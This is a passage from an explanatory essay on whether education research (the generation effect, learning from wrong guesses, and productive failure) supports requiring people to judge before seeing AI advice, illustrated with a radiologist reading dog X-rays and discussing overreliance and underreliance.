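# Trying first: what productive failure and the generation effect suggest about judging before seeing AI advice

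## What does it mean to judge before seeing AI advice, and why compare it with learning?

Judging first means recording your own answer before seeing an AI system's recommendation, then keeping or revising it. The alternative is advice first, where the person sees the recommendation before or while forming a judgment. Designers of decision aids have proposed judging first mainly to protect people from bad recommendations. Teachers have proposed much the same rule to stop students from handing over the thinking that a course is meant to teach. Both groups sometimes cite education research on students who attempt a problem before the teacher explains it, but how much that research supports a rule about AI advice is an open question.

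A veterinary radiologist opens an X-ray of a dog's chest to judge whether the heart is enlarged. An AI system has analysed the same image and estimates a 72% likelihood that it is. With advice first, she sees that figure beside the image from the start. With judging first, the figure stays hidden until she has entered her own answer. She enters "no", presses a button, and then sees the 72% and a red warning triangle. She now has to decide whether to believe her own judgment or the AI's. If she had entered "yes", they would have agreed, and she would probably have gone on to the next image.

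Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, built both of these screens for 19 radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked each of 40 images for 33 possible findings, giving a likelihood, a yes or no, and a note on whether a colleague should take a second look. The paper calls the screen that shows advice first the one-step workflow and the screen where the radiologist judges first the two-step workflow. Radiologists who use software to find nodules in lung scans call it a "concurrent reader" when its prompts are there from the start, and a "second reader" when it comes in after an ordinary reading. These terms appear in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of such tools.

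The workflow controls the order in which things appear on the screen more than the order in which people think. A radiologist who sees the advice first can ignore it until she has made up her mind, and one who has to judge first can click "no" thirty-three times to get to the AI's answers. So requiring an answer doesn't guarantee that she has thought about it, and whether she does depends largely on what the interface asks for.

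### Two ways to misuse advice

The radiologist and the AI can each be right or wrong, which gives four situations. In each one, there is something to gain or lose from the advice.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's own answer is right** | They agree, and the answer is correct. | Switching to the AI's answer is **overreliance**. Keeping her own is correct. |
| **Person's own answer is wrong** | Keeping her own answer is **underreliance**. Switching is correct. | On a yes-or-no question they agree on the same error, and the advice gives her no reason to look again. |

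Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. A design that reduces one can easily increase the other.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers on 100 images and is right on 80 of them. A radiologist ends up with the AI's answer nine times in ten, whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and she is correct on 74 images because she also rejects 2 of the AI's mistakes. Then a new rule makes her warier of all the AI's advice, so she ends up with its answer only seven times in ten, again whether it is right or wrong. She now accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 18, and anyone who looked only at that number would call the rule a success. But she also rejects 24 right answers instead of 8, and her correct total falls from 74 to 62. The rule has made her accept less advice without making her better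 at telling good advice from bad.

Designers want a different change. If she still accepted 72 pieces of right advice but only 10 pieces of wrong advice, she would get 82 images correct. To tell which change has happened, a researcher needs to know both the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they override. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that combines several kinds of data, reports both.

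The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument for ASHAs, India's community health workers. An ASHA who rejects a chatbot's correct answer can fall back on her training, supervisors and peers, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Preventing overreliance is clearly the first priority in that setting. But the argument depends on having an adequate fallback, which a radiologist lacks when she overrules an AI that has correctly marked a tumour she missed.

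These errors are hard to count, which affects how to interpret nearly every experiment on the subject. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the person's answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. The obvious remedy is to collect the person's answer before showing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes in its definitions that the researcher has access to the prediction the person would make without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected an initial answer this way. Four showed the advice first, often alongside the answer-first arrangement.

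So judging first is often how a study measures reliance, rather than what it tests. An experiment in which every participant judges first can compare two kinds of explanation, say, or two ways of displaying the AI's confidence, but it cannot show what judging first does, because nobody worked otherwise. In an experiment that does compare the workflows, the advice-first group has no recorded first answers, so the researcher cannot sort that group into the rows of the table. The researcher can only compare final answers on cases where the AI was right and on cases where it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view of reliance. It counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person would have erred anyway. A stricter convention counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so it cannot be applied to the advice-first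 group.

### Where the comparison with learning comes from

Two findings from research on learning do most of the work in the analogy.

The generation effect is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) named the effect and reported experiments comparing memory for words people supplied themselves, such as "fast" from the cue "rapid–f", with memory for the same words when people read them.

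Productive failure is a teaching design in which students first attempt a problem they cannot yet solve, and a teacher then explains the correct method in relation to their attempts. This second phase is called consolidation. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, use "failure" to mean only that students will typically not reach the solution by themselves.

In both lines of research, the benefit starts with the learner's own attempt, which an AI assistant removes if it answers at once. Some designers have therefore required an attempt first. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo, 2026) describes a classroom exercise called "The Generation Effect Activator", which is explicitly based on the generation effect and productive failure. Students read a technical article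 and write a summary of 50 to 100 words without AI. They then paste the summary into a chatbot, ask which key points they missed or misunderstood, and revise. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) lists a similar teaching technique, an "access-timing gate" that unlocks the AI only after an independent attempt, and describes it as mirroring productive failure.

Ideas from research on learning have also been applied outside classrooms. In *Towards Designing for Resilience*, Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026) describe a tool they built to draft business plans for owners of small firms. Users normally answer a series of questions about their business before the tool produces any text. The researchers argue for more of this "productive friction", meaning deliberate difficulty that makes users stop and think, and they say that research on productive struggle and failure inspired the idea. They also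 want users to be able to skip it, since a shop owner with a deadline may need the document more than time to reflect.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Thinks First?* that a person who has already formed a view has a starting point and something to check the AI's output against. They add that friction is not useful in itself, because people can wait through a fixed delay without thinking. Their writing assistant therefore withholds its full text-generating mode until the user's draft contains a position and at least one argument for it.

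Judging first in decision aids has a different origin, which has little to do with teaching. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took the idea from work on diagnostic error in medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. They called such steps cognitive forcing functions and tested three with AI advice: a 30-second wait, a button that users must press to get the advice, and an initial decision without it. The reasoning was partly about anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen on a later judgment, and partly about curiosity. If the AI contradicted people's answers, they might want to know why and so read its explanation carefully. The curiosity argument resembles productive failure, in which attempting a problem gives students a reason to care about the solution.

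There is little direct evidence for the link. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) uses productive failure as a reason to delay students' access to generative AI, but it reports that no study had yet directly investigated the relationship between the two.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

"Does judging first work?" has at least four answers, because an experiment can measure four separate things.

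The simplest measure is accuracy on the case at hand, or how many of the final answers are correct. Some researchers ask only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, an approach that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes from measuring reliance itself. Accuracy can hide how much the person relies on the AI. A radiologist who copies an AI that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without looking at an X-ray, and she will also repeat all its mistakes.

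Measuring how people respond to wrong advice can show whether they overrely on the AI, but it requires enough cases where the AI is wrong. If a study uses 40 images and the AI is wrong on one in ten, each participant has only four chances to overrely.

Unaided performance is how well a person does without the AI. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) separates this from performance with the AI's help. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient. Each underlying fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up three times with different meals. The first question tested what the person already knew, the second came with the help being studied, and the third came without help. Improvement from the first question to the second measures the benefit of having the AI there, while improvement from the first to the third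 measures learning. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment could not test whether people accept wrong advice.

User ratings are people's reports of whether the system was useful, how much they trusted it, and how hard they had to think. Fogliato and colleagues asked after every image whether the AI had helped. Ratings matter because staff may work around a tool they dislike, but they do not measure any of the other three results. Raees and Papangelis note that a person can report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

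Classroom studies of trying first mostly measure something close to unaided performance, using a test after the lesson. Studies of decision aids mostly measure the first two results. Applying findings from one group of studies to the other therefore means switching to a different outcome.

### Effect size and transfer

Education researchers usually report their findings as an effect size, written d or g. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

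d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is, roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average. Suppose students who attempted a problem first average 68 points on a test, students who had the lesson first average 62, and the standard deviation is 15. Then d = 6/15 = 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group did better than about 66% of the second group. With a standard deviation of 30, the same six points would give d = 0.2, because the groups would overlap more. (The variant g includes a small correction for small samples.)

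Dividing by the spread puts results from tests with different scales on a common scale, so reviewers can average over many studies. It doesn't make the outcomes themselves alike. A d of 0.4 on a statistics test and a d of 0.4 on rejecting wrong AI advice are equally large relative to the spread in each group, but the first doesn't predict the second.

Transfer is the use of what one has learned on problems that differ from those studied. The problems differ slightly in near transfer and greatly in far transfer, with no sharp line between the two. In the classroom study that Kapur and Roll use as their main illustration, students learned about standard deviation. On some test items they had to calculate it, which is not transfer. On others they had to solve problems on normalization (adjusting scores so that they can be compared), which the lessons had never covered. For the radiologist, near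 transfer might be reading chest images from an unfamiliar machine, and far transfer might be reading images of a different part of the body.

Transfer in this sense concerns what a student can do with a correct idea. In a productive-failure lesson, the teacher's method is right, and trying the problem first prepares the student to learn it. A radiologist who judges first then sees a recommendation that may be wrong, often with nobody there to settle the matter, and part of the hope is that her attempt will help her reject bad advice. The classroom evidence supports having her judge first only if the same mechanism is at work in both cases. If the attempt helps by showing people which features of a problem matter, the radiologist should reject more of the bad advice while still accepting the good, and the classroom findings would be a reason to expect this. But if recording an answer mainly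 makes her attached to it, she will reject more good advice as well as more bad, and the classroom findings don't help us decide whether that is a good trade.

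## Do people remember answers they produce better than answers they read?

Usually they do. Across several hundred experiments, people remembered about 58% of the material they had produced and 48% of what they had read. But most of those experiments used word lists, and the advantage can disappear when the experimenter changes the test or puts the produced and read words in separate lists.

### The first experiments

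Slamecka and Graf tested the popular belief that people learn better by doing. Some earlier researchers had let participants make up their own answers, which made the comparison with reading unfair because participants may have chosen words they found easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf instead used cards that gave a cue word and the first letter of the answer, and told participants the rule connecting the two words. Almost everyone then produced the same words that the other participants read.

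In the first experiment, half of the 24 University of Toronto psychology students generated answers and half read them. Each student worked through 100 cards, 20 for each of five rules: association (lamp–light), same category (ruby–diamond), opposite (long–short), synonym (sea–ocean) and rhyme (save–cave).

On the ruby card, a student in the generating group saw "ruby–d" and, knowing that the rule was "same category", said "ruby, diamond" aloud. A student in the reading group saw "ruby–diamond" and said the same two words. Some students had four seconds per card and others went at their own pace. After the last card, each student got a sheet with 100 sets of three words, such as "peer, diamond, critical". In each set, the student circled the word she remembered from the cards and rated her confidence from 1 to 5.

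The students who generated the words recognised more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they got right. Pacing made no difference, and the size of the advantage did not differ reliably between the five rules.

Four more experiments varied the design. In the second, each student generated some words and read others, and still remembered the generated words better, whether or not they knew a test was coming. The third used only rhymes and tested some students on the answers and others on the cue words. Students remembered "cave" better when they had produced it from "save–c" than when they had read it, but they remembered "save" no better.

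The last two experiments tested recall instead of recognition. For free recall, students wrote down every answer they could remember, with no hints. They again remembered more of the words they had generated than of those they had read, though the gap narrowed over five rounds of study and testing. For cued recall, students saw the cue word and supplied its partner. Over five rounds, they recalled 68% of the answers they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

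### How large is the benefit?

*The generation effect: a meta-analytic review* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found an average of 0.40. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed 310 experiments from 126 articles. The percentages at the start of this section come from the 2020 analysis and amount to a benefit of about 10 percentage points.

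That average is probably a little too high. McCurdy and colleagues estimated a benefit of 14 points for experiments with 8 people per condition and 8 points for those with 120. This gap can appear when small experiments that find no benefit go unpublished. Correcting for this leaves a benefit of about 8 points, so unpublished studies probably don't explain the whole effect.

The benefit also seems to depend on how tightly the task constrains the answer. McCurdy and colleagues sorted generation tasks by how much help participants got and compared how well participants remembered the words they had generated.

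| Help given | Example | Recognition | Cued recall | Free recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue word only | open–____ | 75% | 72% | 48% |
| Cue word and rule | "give the opposite": open–____ | 73% | 64% | 35% |
| Cue word, rule and some letters | "give the opposite": open–cl___ | 71% | 57% | 30% |

People recalled more of the words they generated with less help, while the differences in recognition could easily be chance. These figures cover only generated words. They also come from experiments that used different word lists, which may explain part of the pattern. People with a free choice may also pick words that suit them, a problem Slamecka and Graf designed their cards to avoid. McCurdy and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern, because experiments that controlled for it found the same result. The 1978 cards gave a rule, a cue and a letter, so they belong in the bottom row, where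 recall is weakest.

Most of what people need to learn is very different from word lists. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, looked at 20 studies that compared learning from an intact text with learning from a damaged one that participants had to restore, for example by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. The average benefit of restoring the text was g = 0.41, almost the same as for words.

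Extra time doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Restoring a text usually takes longer than reading it, but the benefit was 0.45 in studies that limited the time and 0.37 in studies that didn't.

There are better reasons to doubt how far the text result generalises. The average benefit was 0.63 in studies up to 2000 and 0.28 in later ones. One statistical correction for missing small studies also lowers the overall average to 0.28, although a second check found no sign of selective publication. The benefit was close to zero for texts of more than 900 words, though this is based on only 12 effect sizes. Nearly all the tests covered information that the text stated outright. Only six effect sizes came from tests of ideas that went beyond the text, and their average of 0.21 was not reliably different from zero. So the evidence that generating helps people remember what a text says is much stronger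 than the evidence that it helps them understand it.

### Why would producing an answer help?

Two findings count against the intuitive explanation that people remember a word they produce better because finding it takes more work than reading it. In the 1978 rhyming experiment, students had to attend to "save" in order to find "cave", yet they remembered "save" no better. And when McCurdy and colleagues pooled experiments that compared easy and difficult generation tasks, the benefit was 18 points for the easy tasks and 17 for the difficult ones. These findings don't rule out effort entirely, because each experimenter decided which tasks were difficult, and few measured effort separately.

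Another possibility is that producing a word activates more of its meaning. If so, generating answers shouldn't help people remember meaningless ones. Some experimenters tested this with rhymes, asking participants to complete "sand–ba__" as "band" or "sand–da__" as the nonsense word "dand". In the pooled results, generating improved memory by 13 points for words and 21 points for numbers, but did not improve it for nonsense words. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) found the effect with familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not with unfamiliar ones such as "cheese ketchup". Both halves of "cheese ketchup" are ordinary words, so the effect seems to depend on already knowing the whole answer as a unit.

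Meaning can't fully explain the benefit either, because generating answers also helps with rhymes, which people search for by sound. The pooled benefit was 7 points for rhyming pairs and 12 points for pairs related in meaning. Slamecka and Graf found no reliable difference between their rules, but with 12 or 24 students per experiment, they could easily have missed a gap of that size.

Hirshman and Bjork (1988), in *The Generation Effect: Support for a Two-Factor Theory*, argued that generating an answer makes it more memorable and also strengthens its link to the cue. They gave 80 students 14 pairs of related words, either intact or with the vowels missing from the second word. On a cued recall test, students who had generated the words got 88% right and students who had read them got 66%. In free recall the figures were 43% and 36%, a difference that could have been due to chance. If generating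 only made the answer more memorable, it would be hard to explain why the benefit was three times as large when the cue was present. The cued test came after 20 minutes and the free test after 5, but Hirshman later found the same pattern with different words and equal delays.

McCurdy and colleagues think this two-factor theory has the best support of the theories about memory for the answer itself. Their main evidence is that generating answers helped on every kind of test, by 14 points in recognition, 13 in cued recall and 10 in free recall. This is weak evidence for this theory over the others, because several of them would also allow for a benefit on all three tests.

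The last explanation is that people remember best when a test draws on the same kind of thinking they did while studying. Finding a word's opposite makes people think about meaning, while reading the opposite leaves them more attention for how it looks. McCurdy and colleagues found that generating words improved memory for details such as where a word had come from by 8 points, but reduced memory for visual details such as print colour by 5 points. The drop suggests that generating a word does not strengthen memory for everything about it.

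A similar idea explains some of the variation between texts. For factual texts, unscrambling sentences gave a benefit of 0.77 and filling in letters only 0.23. Schindler and Richter argue that this is because factual texts already draw attention to individual facts, so readers gain more from a task that makes them work out how the facts fit together. Stories have a familiar structure that already helps readers make those connections. For stories, filling in letters gave the larger benefit, 0.57 against 0.36, although that difference could be due to chance.

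On this view, a generation task is useful when it gets people to do some thinking that they would otherwise have skipped.

### Mixed and separate lists

Slamecka and Graf found the generation effect in free recall when each student generated some words and read others. Many later experimenters had one group generate a whole list and another group read it. In free recall, the advantage of generating then often disappeared, and sometimes the readers did better.

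*Instability in memory phenomena* (McDaniel and Bugg, 2008) explains this through memory for order. People trying to recall a list of unrelated words rely partly on the sequence in which they saw them. Generating a word focuses attention on that word and away from the sequence. Someone who generates a whole list therefore remembers the individual words better but their order worse, and the two effects can cancel out. When a list mixes read and generated words, the disruption to order affects both kinds about equally, so the generated words are still remembered better.

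Karpicke and Zaromb (2010), in *Retrieval mode distinguishes the testing effect from the generation effect*, found that students recalled generated words better than read words when a list mixed the two, but about equally well when the two were in separate lists. With mixed lists, they recalled 32% of generated words and 22% of read words. With separate lists, they recalled 28% and 27%. In another experiment, students had to put sets of eight word pairs back in their original order. Those who had read the pairs placed 56% correctly, and those who had generated them placed 26% correctly.

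People remember words they generate better than words they read even when the two kinds are in separate lists. McCurdy and colleagues pooled all types of test and found a benefit of 10 points with separate lists, compared with 14 points with mixed lists. Mixing the lists therefore increases the effect, but it doesn't explain all of it, as a sceptic might suggest on the grounds that people with a mixed list pay more attention to the words they have to generate and neglect the rest.

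Separate lists are closer to how people would use the technique. Karpicke and Zaromb point out that a student who adopts a study method tends to apply it to all the material, rather than generating half the concepts in a chapter and reading the other half. Likewise, a radiologist whose software makes her judge first will usually have to do so on every image. The smaller benefit is therefore the better guide to what either could expect.

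The benefit of generating may grow with delay. The pooled benefit was 16 points when the test came more than a day later and 10 points when it came immediately, but few experiments waited that long. McCurdy and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people at first recalled more of the words they had read, but forgot them faster, so that two days later they recalled slightly more of the words they had generated. There is no such trend for texts. The benefit after one or two weeks was 0.33, slightly below the average, based on nine effect sizes.

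### Retrieval practice is a different exercise

In retrieval practice, people try to recall something they have already studied, usually by taking a test on it. This looks a lot like generating an answer, and teachers and researchers often group the two together.

Karpicke and Zaromb separated generating a word from deliberately recalling it by changing only the instructions. Sixty students first saw 40 words, including "love". One group then read pairs such as "heart–love", while the other two groups saw "heart–l_v_". One of these two groups completed it with the first word that came to mind, and the other used it as a clue to recall a word from the earlier list. Both groups found just over 70% of the words and took about four seconds over each. When all the students later tried to recall the whole list, those who had read the pairs remembered 27%, those who had generated words remembered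 28%, and those who had deliberately recalled them remembered 38%.

Trying to remember a word had a benefit that producing the same word didn't. Effort may also matter more when people are trying to remember. *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* (2014), a meta-analysis of experiments comparing tests with further study, found that a first test helped more if it required recall rather than only recognition, which fits the idea that harder retrieval does more good.

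A radiologist reading a dog's X-ray draws on years of training, but she has never studied the answer for that dog. Her task is more like generating an answer than recalling a studied one, so the stronger results for retrieval practice are not direct evidence for making her judge before she sees AI advice.

### What the tests measure

All these experiments measure how well people later remember material that the experimenters gave them or led them to produce. The answers people produce are also usually right. In the first 1978 experiment, the median error rate was 6%, and Slamecka and Graf left the failed items out of the scoring. With rhymes, errors fell below 1%. Slamecka and Graf wondered whether people would still benefit if they failed to find a word and then saw it. Later researchers tested something close to this with wrong guesses.

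None of the tests required students to evaluate someone else's answer. A student shown "peer, diamond, critical" had to say which word had been on a card, not whether "diamond" was a good answer to "ruby". The closest task was in the second 1978 experiment, which also tested whether students remembered generating or reading each word they recognised. They were right 74% of the time. But a radiologist who disagrees with the AI could remember her own answer perfectly and still be wrong to keep it.

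## Does a wrong guess help or harm learning from the correction?

A wrong guess usually helps, as long as the correct answer follows. People who guess wrongly and then see the right answer tend to remember it better than people who spend the same time just studying it. Psychologists call this errorful generation, or pretesting when the guess answers a test question. The finding was surprising because many educators believed that students who make a mistake once are likely to repeat it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and others had recommended "errorless learning", in which teachers arrange lessons so that students rarely make mistakes.

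### Guessing the partner of a word

In 1983 Slamecka and Fevreiski gave people word pairs with letters missing from the second word. Anyone who couldn't find the word within four seconds was then shown it for three seconds. People later recalled the words they had failed to find better than words they had only read. But in 93% of the failures people gave no answer at all, so the experiment did not show what happens when people give a wrong one.

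In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning* (2009), Kornell, Hays and Bjork chose materials that almost guaranteed a wrong answer. In two experiments they asked about invented facts, such as which peace treaty ended the "Calumet War". In the other four they used pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale" and "mammal". People who are shown "whale" and asked for a related word rarely say "mammal".

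In the fourth experiment, one group saw "whale" and had eight seconds to guess its partner, then saw "whale–mammal" for five seconds. Another group saw the complete pair for all 13 seconds. The guesses were wrong 97% of the time, and the researchers left the correct ones out of the scoring. The guessers remembered more of the pairs, even though they had less than half as long with the right answer and had just produced a competing wrong one. Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong* puts the improvement at about 10 percent, both immediately and after an average of 38 hours.

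Yan, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Why does guessing incorrectly enhance, rather than impair, retention?*, repeated the experiment with the same timings. Each of 34 students guessed first for half of 60 pairs and only studied the other half. Five minutes later, they recalled 79% of the answers they had guessed wrongly and 59% of those they had only studied. In another experiment, 29 students took the test about two and a half days later and recalled 32% and 23%. The gap in percentage points was smaller after the longer delay, but guessing improved recall by roughly a third in both experiments.

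One objection is that participants could do well on the final test by learning that their guesses were always wrong. Yan and colleagues checked this by telling some participants that half their guesses were correct, whatever they had typed. For the remaining pairs, guessing wrongly still gave an advantage of 12 percentage points over not guessing, compared with 15 for participants whose guesses almost always counted as wrong. That difference could easily be chance. Participants also remembered 80% of the guesses the software had accepted, a higher share than they remembered of the corrected answers.

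### Asking questions before a text

In *The Pretesting Effect*, Richland, Kornell and Kao tested the idea on material closer to coursework. Students read a two-page text about an artist who lost his colour vision after a brain injury. One group spent two minutes answering five questions, such as "What is total color blindness caused by brain damage called?", and then read for eight minutes. The other group read for ten minutes. Everyone then took a ten-question test that included the five questions the first group had already tried.

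The first group got between 5% and 22% of the answers right beforehand, depending on the experiment. The researchers dropped those questions from the scores of the students who had answered them correctly. This removed some easy questions from this group's scores only, so if anything it made the benefit look smaller.

The questions might have helped just by showing students which facts to look for, so in four of the five experiments the researchers put key facts in italics or bold for both groups.

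| Experiment | Key facts in the text | Tried to answer first | Read for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unmarked | 75% | 56% |
| 2 | Sentences in italics | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Keywords in bold | 82% | 64% |
| 4 (test a week later) | Keywords in bold | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | Phrases in italics | 90% | 63% |

In the fifth experiment, a third group memorised the questions and wrote them down without answering them. These students scored 78%. Knowing the questions therefore added about 15 points, and trying to answer them added another 12. With about 25 students in each group, neither figure is precise. Some of the memorisers may have tried to answer the questions in their heads, in which case trying to answer added more than 12 points.

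Other researchers have found similar benefits. *Interpolated pretesting can boost memory of related and distinct prose materials* reports an experiment in which participants recalled 63% of the facts they had guessed wrongly beforehand, while participants who only studied recalled 49%. Most of this research uses students, but *The pretesting effect is robust throughout adulthood* (Yan, Rea and Sana, 2025) tested 273 adults aged 18 to 82 and found that the benefit did not depend on age.

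St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Guessing as a learning intervention*, combined studies of asking people questions before a text or lecture. The average benefit was g = 0.54 for the information the questions covered (97 effect sizes) and 0.04 for everything else in the same material (91 effect sizes). Some experimenters had found that the questions improved memory for the rest of the text, and others that they worsened it. If the same holds for decision aids, a radiologist who judges only whether a dog's heart is enlarged before seeing the AI's findings should not expect to remember more of those about its lungs.

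The 0.54 is only a rough guide to the effect of judging first, because St. Hilaire and colleagues left out experiments in which the answer appears directly after the guess. In the studies they included, students had to find the answer among other information. A radiologist who enters "no" and immediately sees the AI's estimate is more like the people guessing the partner of "whale".

### Which guesses help?

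A wrong guess seems to help only when it is related to the answer. Huelser and Metcalfe (2012), in *Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it*, had participants either guess for five seconds and then study the correct word pair for five, or study the pair for five or ten seconds without guessing. Guessing led to the best recall when the two words were related, but gave no benefit when they were unrelated. A computer analysis of word meanings showed that people's wrong guesses were close in meaning to the answer only for the related pairs.

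A radiologist's wrong answer is usually of the related kind, since she is choosing between diagnoses she knows. But the effect of guessing may also depend on what her interface lets her enter. Yan and colleagues describe an experiment by Grimaldi and Karpicke in which guessing no longer helped when a hint such as "tide–wa____" pushed participants towards one particular wrong word. Yan and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen that word as another correct answer rather than as a mistake. The hint may also have stopped them from thinking about other words. A yes-or-no box doesn't suggest an answer in this way, but a radiologist can fill it in without considering several possibilities.

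The evidence on delayed corrections is mixed. *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012) found that guessing the second word of a pair helped when the correction came immediately, but that most of the benefit was lost when it came later. *The Pretesting Effect* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025) found a benefit even when participants waited 24 or 48 hours, though an immediate correction worked better. Kornell had also found a benefit with delayed answers to trivia questions. Delay may matter less for trivia because a trivia question has a true answer that people can go on wondering about, while the word paired with "whale" is whatever the experimenter chose.

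### Confident mistakes

*Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2001) found that people were more likely to correct mistakes they had made with high confidence, even though these might seem the hardest to correct. This is called the hypercorrection effect. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, saw the correct answer when they were wrong, and were tested again later.

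Surprise is one explanation. In a later experiment, Butterfield and Metcalfe played faint tones while participants read the corrections. Participants missed more tones when they had just learned that a confident answer was wrong, which suggests that the correction took up their attention.

Another explanation is that people make confident mistakes about subjects they know well. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has probably heard of Canberra, so they have little new to learn. Metcalfe and Finn (2011) found support for this too. Participants were more likely to get the answer right on a second guess, before they were told the answer, after a confident mistake than after an unsure one. Experimenters cannot randomly assign people to be confident, so it is hard to tell how much of hypercorrection comes from confidence and how much from knowledge of the subject.

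The correction may not last. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) gave some participants the final test a week later. These participants were still more likely to correct mistakes they had made confidently than ones they had been less sure of. But when they had forgotten the right answer, they were also more likely to repeat a mistake they had made confidently.

People also repeat ordinary wrong guesses after being corrected. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, participants gave their old guess instead of the right answer 1.4% of the time after five minutes and 12.4% of the time after two and a half days. After the longer delay, they remembered 44% of their wrong guesses but only 32% of the right answers. They still did better than if they had never guessed, but some would have needed the correction again.

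Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) found that students learned more when teachers discussed with them why they had made their errors than when teachers concentrated on reaching the correct solution.

### Why would a wrong guess help?

The best-supported explanation in the word-pair experiments is that guessing brings related knowledge to mind. Someone trying to find a partner for "whale" may think of the sea, fish and other large animals. When "mammal" appears, they have more to connect it with. This explains why guessing didn't help with unrelated pairs, and why a delay could remove the benefit, since people would have stopped thinking about whales by the time they saw the answer.

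It is less clear how this would work when people know nothing about the question. In *The benefits of impossible tests* (2021), Seabrooke, Mitchell and colleagues asked participants to guess the English meanings of unfamiliar Finnish words. Guessing improved their later recognition of the correct translations. But recognising a translation is easier than recalling it, so guessing may help people notice and remember a translation without helping them connect it to the Finnish word.

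The wrong guess might also help people recall the right answer. Yan and colleagues tested students five minutes after they studied. The students recalled 85% of the right answers when they also remembered their guess. When they had forgotten the guess, they recalled 59%, the same as for pairs they had only studied. But some pairs may have held their attention better, making both the guess and the answer easier to remember. Metcalfe and Huelser argue in *Learning from errors is attributable to episodic recollection rather than semantic mediation* that the benefit comes from remembering the occasion itself, including the mistake and its correction, rather than from a link in meaning between the two words.

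Surprise could explain the benefit more generally, if people learn most when an answer is far from what they expected. Hypercorrection fits this idea, but the results for unrelated words do not, because those guesses were the furthest from the answer in meaning and did not help.

For texts and lectures, the main explanation is that students pay more attention to the answers, either because they remember the questions or because the questions make them curious. St. Hilaire and colleagues found some support for this, and it fits the finding that questions don't help students learn material they weren't asked about. They also describe an experiment on curiosity by Bull and Dizney. Some students answered a plain question about why the Balinese sent their daughters to train as teachers. Others answered a more puzzling version about why high-caste families did so when people generally see teaching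 as a middle-class job. Only the puzzling questions improved memory.

Curiosity was also one of Buçinca and colleagues' reasons for having people judge before seeing AI advice. But directing students to the right part of a page can't fully explain the benefit of a wrong guess, because people remember "mammal" better after one even when "whale–mammal" is the only thing on the screen.

### What happens without a correction?

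Every benefit described so far depends on people seeing the right answer. In experiments described by St. Hilaire and colleagues, students answered questions and then took notes on a video lecture. The questions helped them only with answers they wrote down. For information missing from their notes, they did about as well as students who had not seen the questions.

Guessing without a correction can also do harm. Richland and colleagues describe a study in which university and high school students answered old questions from the SAT II, a set of American college admission tests, without learning the right answers. On a later test, the students who had done fairly well at first improved. The weaker university students did not, and the high school students did worse than if they had never tried the questions.

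A radiologist often lacks this kind of correction, because the AI's advice may itself be wrong. The ultrasound scan that would show whether the dog's heart is enlarged may come weeks later, or the owner may decide against it. Unless someone sends her the result, she never learns whether her guess was right.

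## How does attempting a problem before being taught improve learning?

Trying a problem first seems to prepare students to understand the lesson. It makes them use what they already know and shows them the limits of that knowledge. The teacher can also compare their attempts with the correct method. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons and found that students who tried first understood new ideas better than students who were taught first, but were no better at carrying out procedures.

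These attempts involve much more than guessing a word. Students may work on one problem for an hour or more, and they are then corrected through a lesson on why their methods fell short.

### Where the idea came from

In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) asked when a lecture is a good way to teach. They imagined a winning football coach explaining his methods to other coaches. These coaches can learn a lot just by listening, because they have spent years facing the problems his methods solve. Someone without that experience can only memorise what he says.

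Beginners may not notice how much they are missing. Most people can follow a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors, but someone who knows scissors pictures heavy shears with a blade that rests on the table. Schwartz and Bransford thought students could learn to see such distinctions by comparing "contrasting cases", examples that differ in important ways.

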